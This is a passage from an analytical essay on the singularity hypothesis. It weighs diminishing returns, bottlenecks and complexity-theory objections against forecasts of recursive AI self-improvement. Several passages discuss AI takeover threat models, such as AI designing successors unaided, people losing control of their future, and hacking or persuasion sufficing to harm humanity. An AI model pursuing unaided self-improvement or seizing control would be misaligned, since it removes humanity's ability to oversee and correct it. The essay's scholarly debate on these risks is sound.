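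Defenders of the singularity hypothesis also distinguish the milder versions from the infinite one. Chalmers, replying to 26 commentators in *The Singularity* (2012), defined a singularity as a rapid rise to an intelligence far above the human level. That definition allows intelligence to have a limit, as long as the limit is higher than that. More recently, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson distinguished a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argued that the weak hypothesis has stronger arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but treats rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement as credible.

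### Which objections carry over?

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts published criticism of the intelligence explosion into four types: doubts about the growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how people argue for catastrophic risk. None of the four is specifically about infinity. The main objections affect the infinite and milder versions differently.

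| Objection | Infinite version | Finite explosion | Superhuman AI without runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter, energy and speed are finite | Ruled out by known physics | Has a very distant ceiling | Unaffected |
| Each round takes some minimum time | Ruled out | Slower in its fastest phase | Unaffected |
| Ideas get harder to find | Ruled out if research pays back too little | Fails or ends early under the same condition | Arrives later |
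| Some steps resist speeding up | Ruled out by a single such step | Limited in speed | Arrives later |
| Hard problems need disproportionate computing power | Can't solve everything | Pays more for each gain | Mostly unaffected |
| Intelligence isn't one quantity | Has no clear meaning | Needs a defined measure | Needs a list of tasks |

Physical limits may change the forecast very little. In Bostrom's 2014 model, as described in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If physics stopped the curve at a thousand times its starting level, the forecast would lose only its last three days or so and remain almost as dramatic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola can fit reality for a short time and still cover a very large range of capability.

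Thorstad also raised more immediate physical obstacles. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These matter more for a finite explosion than the ultimate limits on computing, because they could slow progress within decades. But they mostly concern hardware, and in several models of an explosion, the supply of chips is fixed and only the software improves.

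### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

Thorstad argues mainly against a finite explosion. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude and human history changes course. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level. He separates this hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

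He argues that such an extraordinary forecast needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the easiest ones are gone. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put in far more money and labour.

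This doesn't settle the matter, because AI could increase the amount of research faster than the difficulty rises. A reader made this point in the discussion under *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper. Suppose every doubling of AI's capability also doubles the research it does each month, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find, and the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 and 5.1 months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, progress slows, and they take 12, 15, 18.75 and 23.4 months.

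The dividing line is a factor of exactly two. Economists usually express this factor as the *returns to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Returns above 1 produce acceleration, and the two cases above have returns of about 1.7 and 0.76. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reported that the returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence was inconclusive. Tadepalli compared several estimates.

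| Software studied | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI efficiency, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range that excludes slowing down.

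Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, added a second condition. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must also keep learning new ones. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more and more work. Tadepalli estimated the returns for new tasks at 3.45, well above 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

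When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warned that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs span only the published evidence and the data come from past AI development. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. So diminishing returns are a serious objection to a finite explosion, but on present evidence they don't rule it out.

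Simple versions of these models assume that twice as many copies of an AI do twice as much research. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini defended this assumption with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. Copies of Ava could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that hires more people must accept less and less talented ones. A critic answered that the copies would all share Ava's blind spots. Both points seem right, and the critic's probably matters more as the number of copies grows. Tadepalli similarly complained that the simple models imply that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

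#### Bottlenecks and scales

Thorstad also argued that one bottleneck is enough to halt an explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That limit rules out infinite speed, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into a decade, so the bottleneck is compatible with one of the milder forecasts.

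His last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. Chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power had produced roughly linear gains. Kurzweil similarly told Kelly that adding each level to an AI's hierarchy takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms.

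But the objection depends on the scale, since steady gains in a chess rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Walsh, a skeptic of the Singularity, pointed out that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so.

METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is a candidate. Tadepalli reports that it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. This partly meets the challenge, but AI companies were also using far more computing power, and by one estimate better algorithms account for only 46 percent of the growth. A longer horizon also doesn't prove that AI has become proportionally better at designing AI, which an explosion requires.

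#### The case for an explosion

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines specific opposing arguments. Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person didn't. Thorstad replied that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It may also show that Turing was unusually good at design, not just slightly more intelligent than his colleagues.

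Bostrom's model becomes infinite because he assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort behind better chips had risen enormously. Correcting this weakens the case for the thousandfold rise as well as the infinity, so it weakens the forecast far more than any physical limit does.

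Some sceptics point to the lack of successful experiments. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), every experiment designed to test the hypothesis produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. The paper also quotes a review that called the hypothesis irrelevant under current training methods, because people control every stage. The 2026 evidence that AI speeds up AI research makes "irrelevant" hard to defend. But people still set the goals and check the results, and nobody has observed a long series of AI systems that each design a better successor unaided.

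People also disagree about how long the growth must last. In the discussion under *Summary*, a reader asked why a few days wouldn't be enough. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing a black hole's event horizon. The reader answered that the break in history comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. On that definition, the mildest version could be enough for such a break, and Thorstad's arguments about sustained growth would matter much less.

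### Are some problems too hard for any machine?

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, every known exact method becomes impractically slow on the hardest long lists. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued that designing minds may be similar. He calculated that if the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, which would not lead to runaway self-improvement.

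The essayist Gwern Branwen, who quotes Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, pointed out that an AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's figure of 70 percent also conflicts with his own example, in which the team had designed an AI twice as intelligent as the team.

Naam's second article used a more consistent model. In it, a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, which takes four times as much work as creating another of intelligence 1. If every generation has the same time and hardware, each new mind's intelligence is twice the square root of its designer's. The table compares this with a case where the AI's hardware doubles for each later generation.

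| Mind | Intelligence with fixed hardware | Intelligence with doubling hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 16 |
| Eventual limit | 4 | None |

As Naam said, intelligence doesn't run away if the hardware is fixed. But the process still ends with a machine four times as intelligent as the whole team that started it, so his model predicts superhuman AI. If the hardware keeps doubling, intelligence doubles in every generation, even though the difficulty rises just as steeply. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out new hardware arriving over time, and Gwern's main objection to the model is that a capable AI could acquire more resources.

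If the difficulty rises exponentially, Naam's case is stronger. With fixed hardware, intelligence then levels off at about 3.1. With doubling hardware, intelligence keeps rising, but the gain per generation shrinks towards 0.7. We don't know which of these assumptions, if any, describes the design of real minds.

Complexity theory is also a weaker guide to practical problems than it seems. Its most discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. People have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 percent of the best. Naam's examples included protein folding, which is very hard to calculate exactly. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins without solving the general problem.

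The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics will never run out of work. Gwern pointed out in reply that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and computers already outplayed people at both. AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics too. Complexity limits human brains as much as computers, so we can't conclude from it that people will stay ahead.

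Small advantages can also have large effects. In Gwern's comparison, the best chess program of 2016 was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which gives it an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, a person has 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet people came to control the planet.

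Walsh's version of the argument is more careful than Naam's. He accepted that rules of thumb often work well in practice, but noted that a superhuman intelligence still couldn't find good solutions to some problems, even approximate ones. That is true, and it rules out an all-powerful machine, but a machine only needs better approximations than ours to outperform people.

### Attacking the weakest version, defending the safest

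Somebody who proves that the universe is finite and then dismisses superhuman AI has attacked a *straw man*, a weak or distorted version of an opponent's view. Gwern accused Naam of this, because neither Good nor Vinge had said that intelligence must increase forever. They cared that it would end up above the human level.

The accusation is only partly fair. Naam was answering the "hard takeoff" scenario, in which a godlike intelligence appears almost instantly, and some people did expect that. It's also reasonable to criticise the infinite version in response to Tipler or a literal reading of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. But it's a mistake to count levelling off against the milder versions, because intelligence could level off far above the human level.

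Believers can make the opposite mistake of advancing an exciting claim and, when challenged, defending only a modest one that is easier to support. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the *motte-and-bailey*, after medieval castles whose owners used the open land (the bailey) in peacetime and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) under attack. Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's promise that the Singularity will reverse ageing, end hunger and make even death a soluble problem. Anyone who makes such promises and then defends them only by showing that AI speeds up programming is using this tactic.

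Someone who defends the infinite version and then switches to a milder one without admitting it is evading criticism. Different people who defend different versions are not doing this, but because they all use the word "Singularity", their honest disagreement looks like evasion. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson avoid the problem by saying which version each argument supports.

People who retreat to a milder version should also give up any conclusions that depend on the stronger one. Thorstad applies this to the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals and governments have more time to respond, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. If it has ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion instead of "cognitive superpowers", proponents need to show how those abilities would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently limit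 its future. And if the danger is distant, there is less reason to act now.

The first two of these points still hold. The third has weakened since Thorstad made it in 2024, because the forecasts in the last section put superhuman AI researchers a year or two away, and most of their methods don't assume an explosion.

### When is a mild version too vague to test?

Weakening a forecast makes it more likely to be true, but if it is weakened enough, nothing could show that it was false. "AI will change the world a great deal" is almost certainly true, but we learn nothing from it about recursive self-improvement. Most of the 2026 announcements that the Singularity had begun had this problem, and so did some earlier ones. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Musk as placing us "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025, and Altman as saying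 that June that we were past it. Neither quotation identifies a measurable event between those dates, although together they suggest there was one.

The paper interprets the event horizon as the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. Under that interpretation, Altman's statement is testable, and it was premature, since people were still directing the research more than a year later.

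A useful forecast of a mild Singularity should specify what will grow, by how much and by when. Some of the best-known forecasts leave out the unit. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum at a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, but there is no agreed scale for measuring this. The LessWrong commenter's version is better because anyone could check whether an AI that costs a dollar an hour beats people in every intellectual field.

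A forecast of an explosion should also specify the cause, since AI could become superhuman through larger budgets alone. Under Tadepalli's definition, progress counts as an explosion only if it would keep accelerating with the same people and the same chips. No company will run that experiment, but the returns to research offer an indirect test. Tadepalli assumes that research effort at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year, so meeting one of the two conditions for an explosion requires AI's efficiency at a fixed set of tasks to improve more than 2.4-fold a year. The central estimate of that improvement is 2.5-fold, with a plausible range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.
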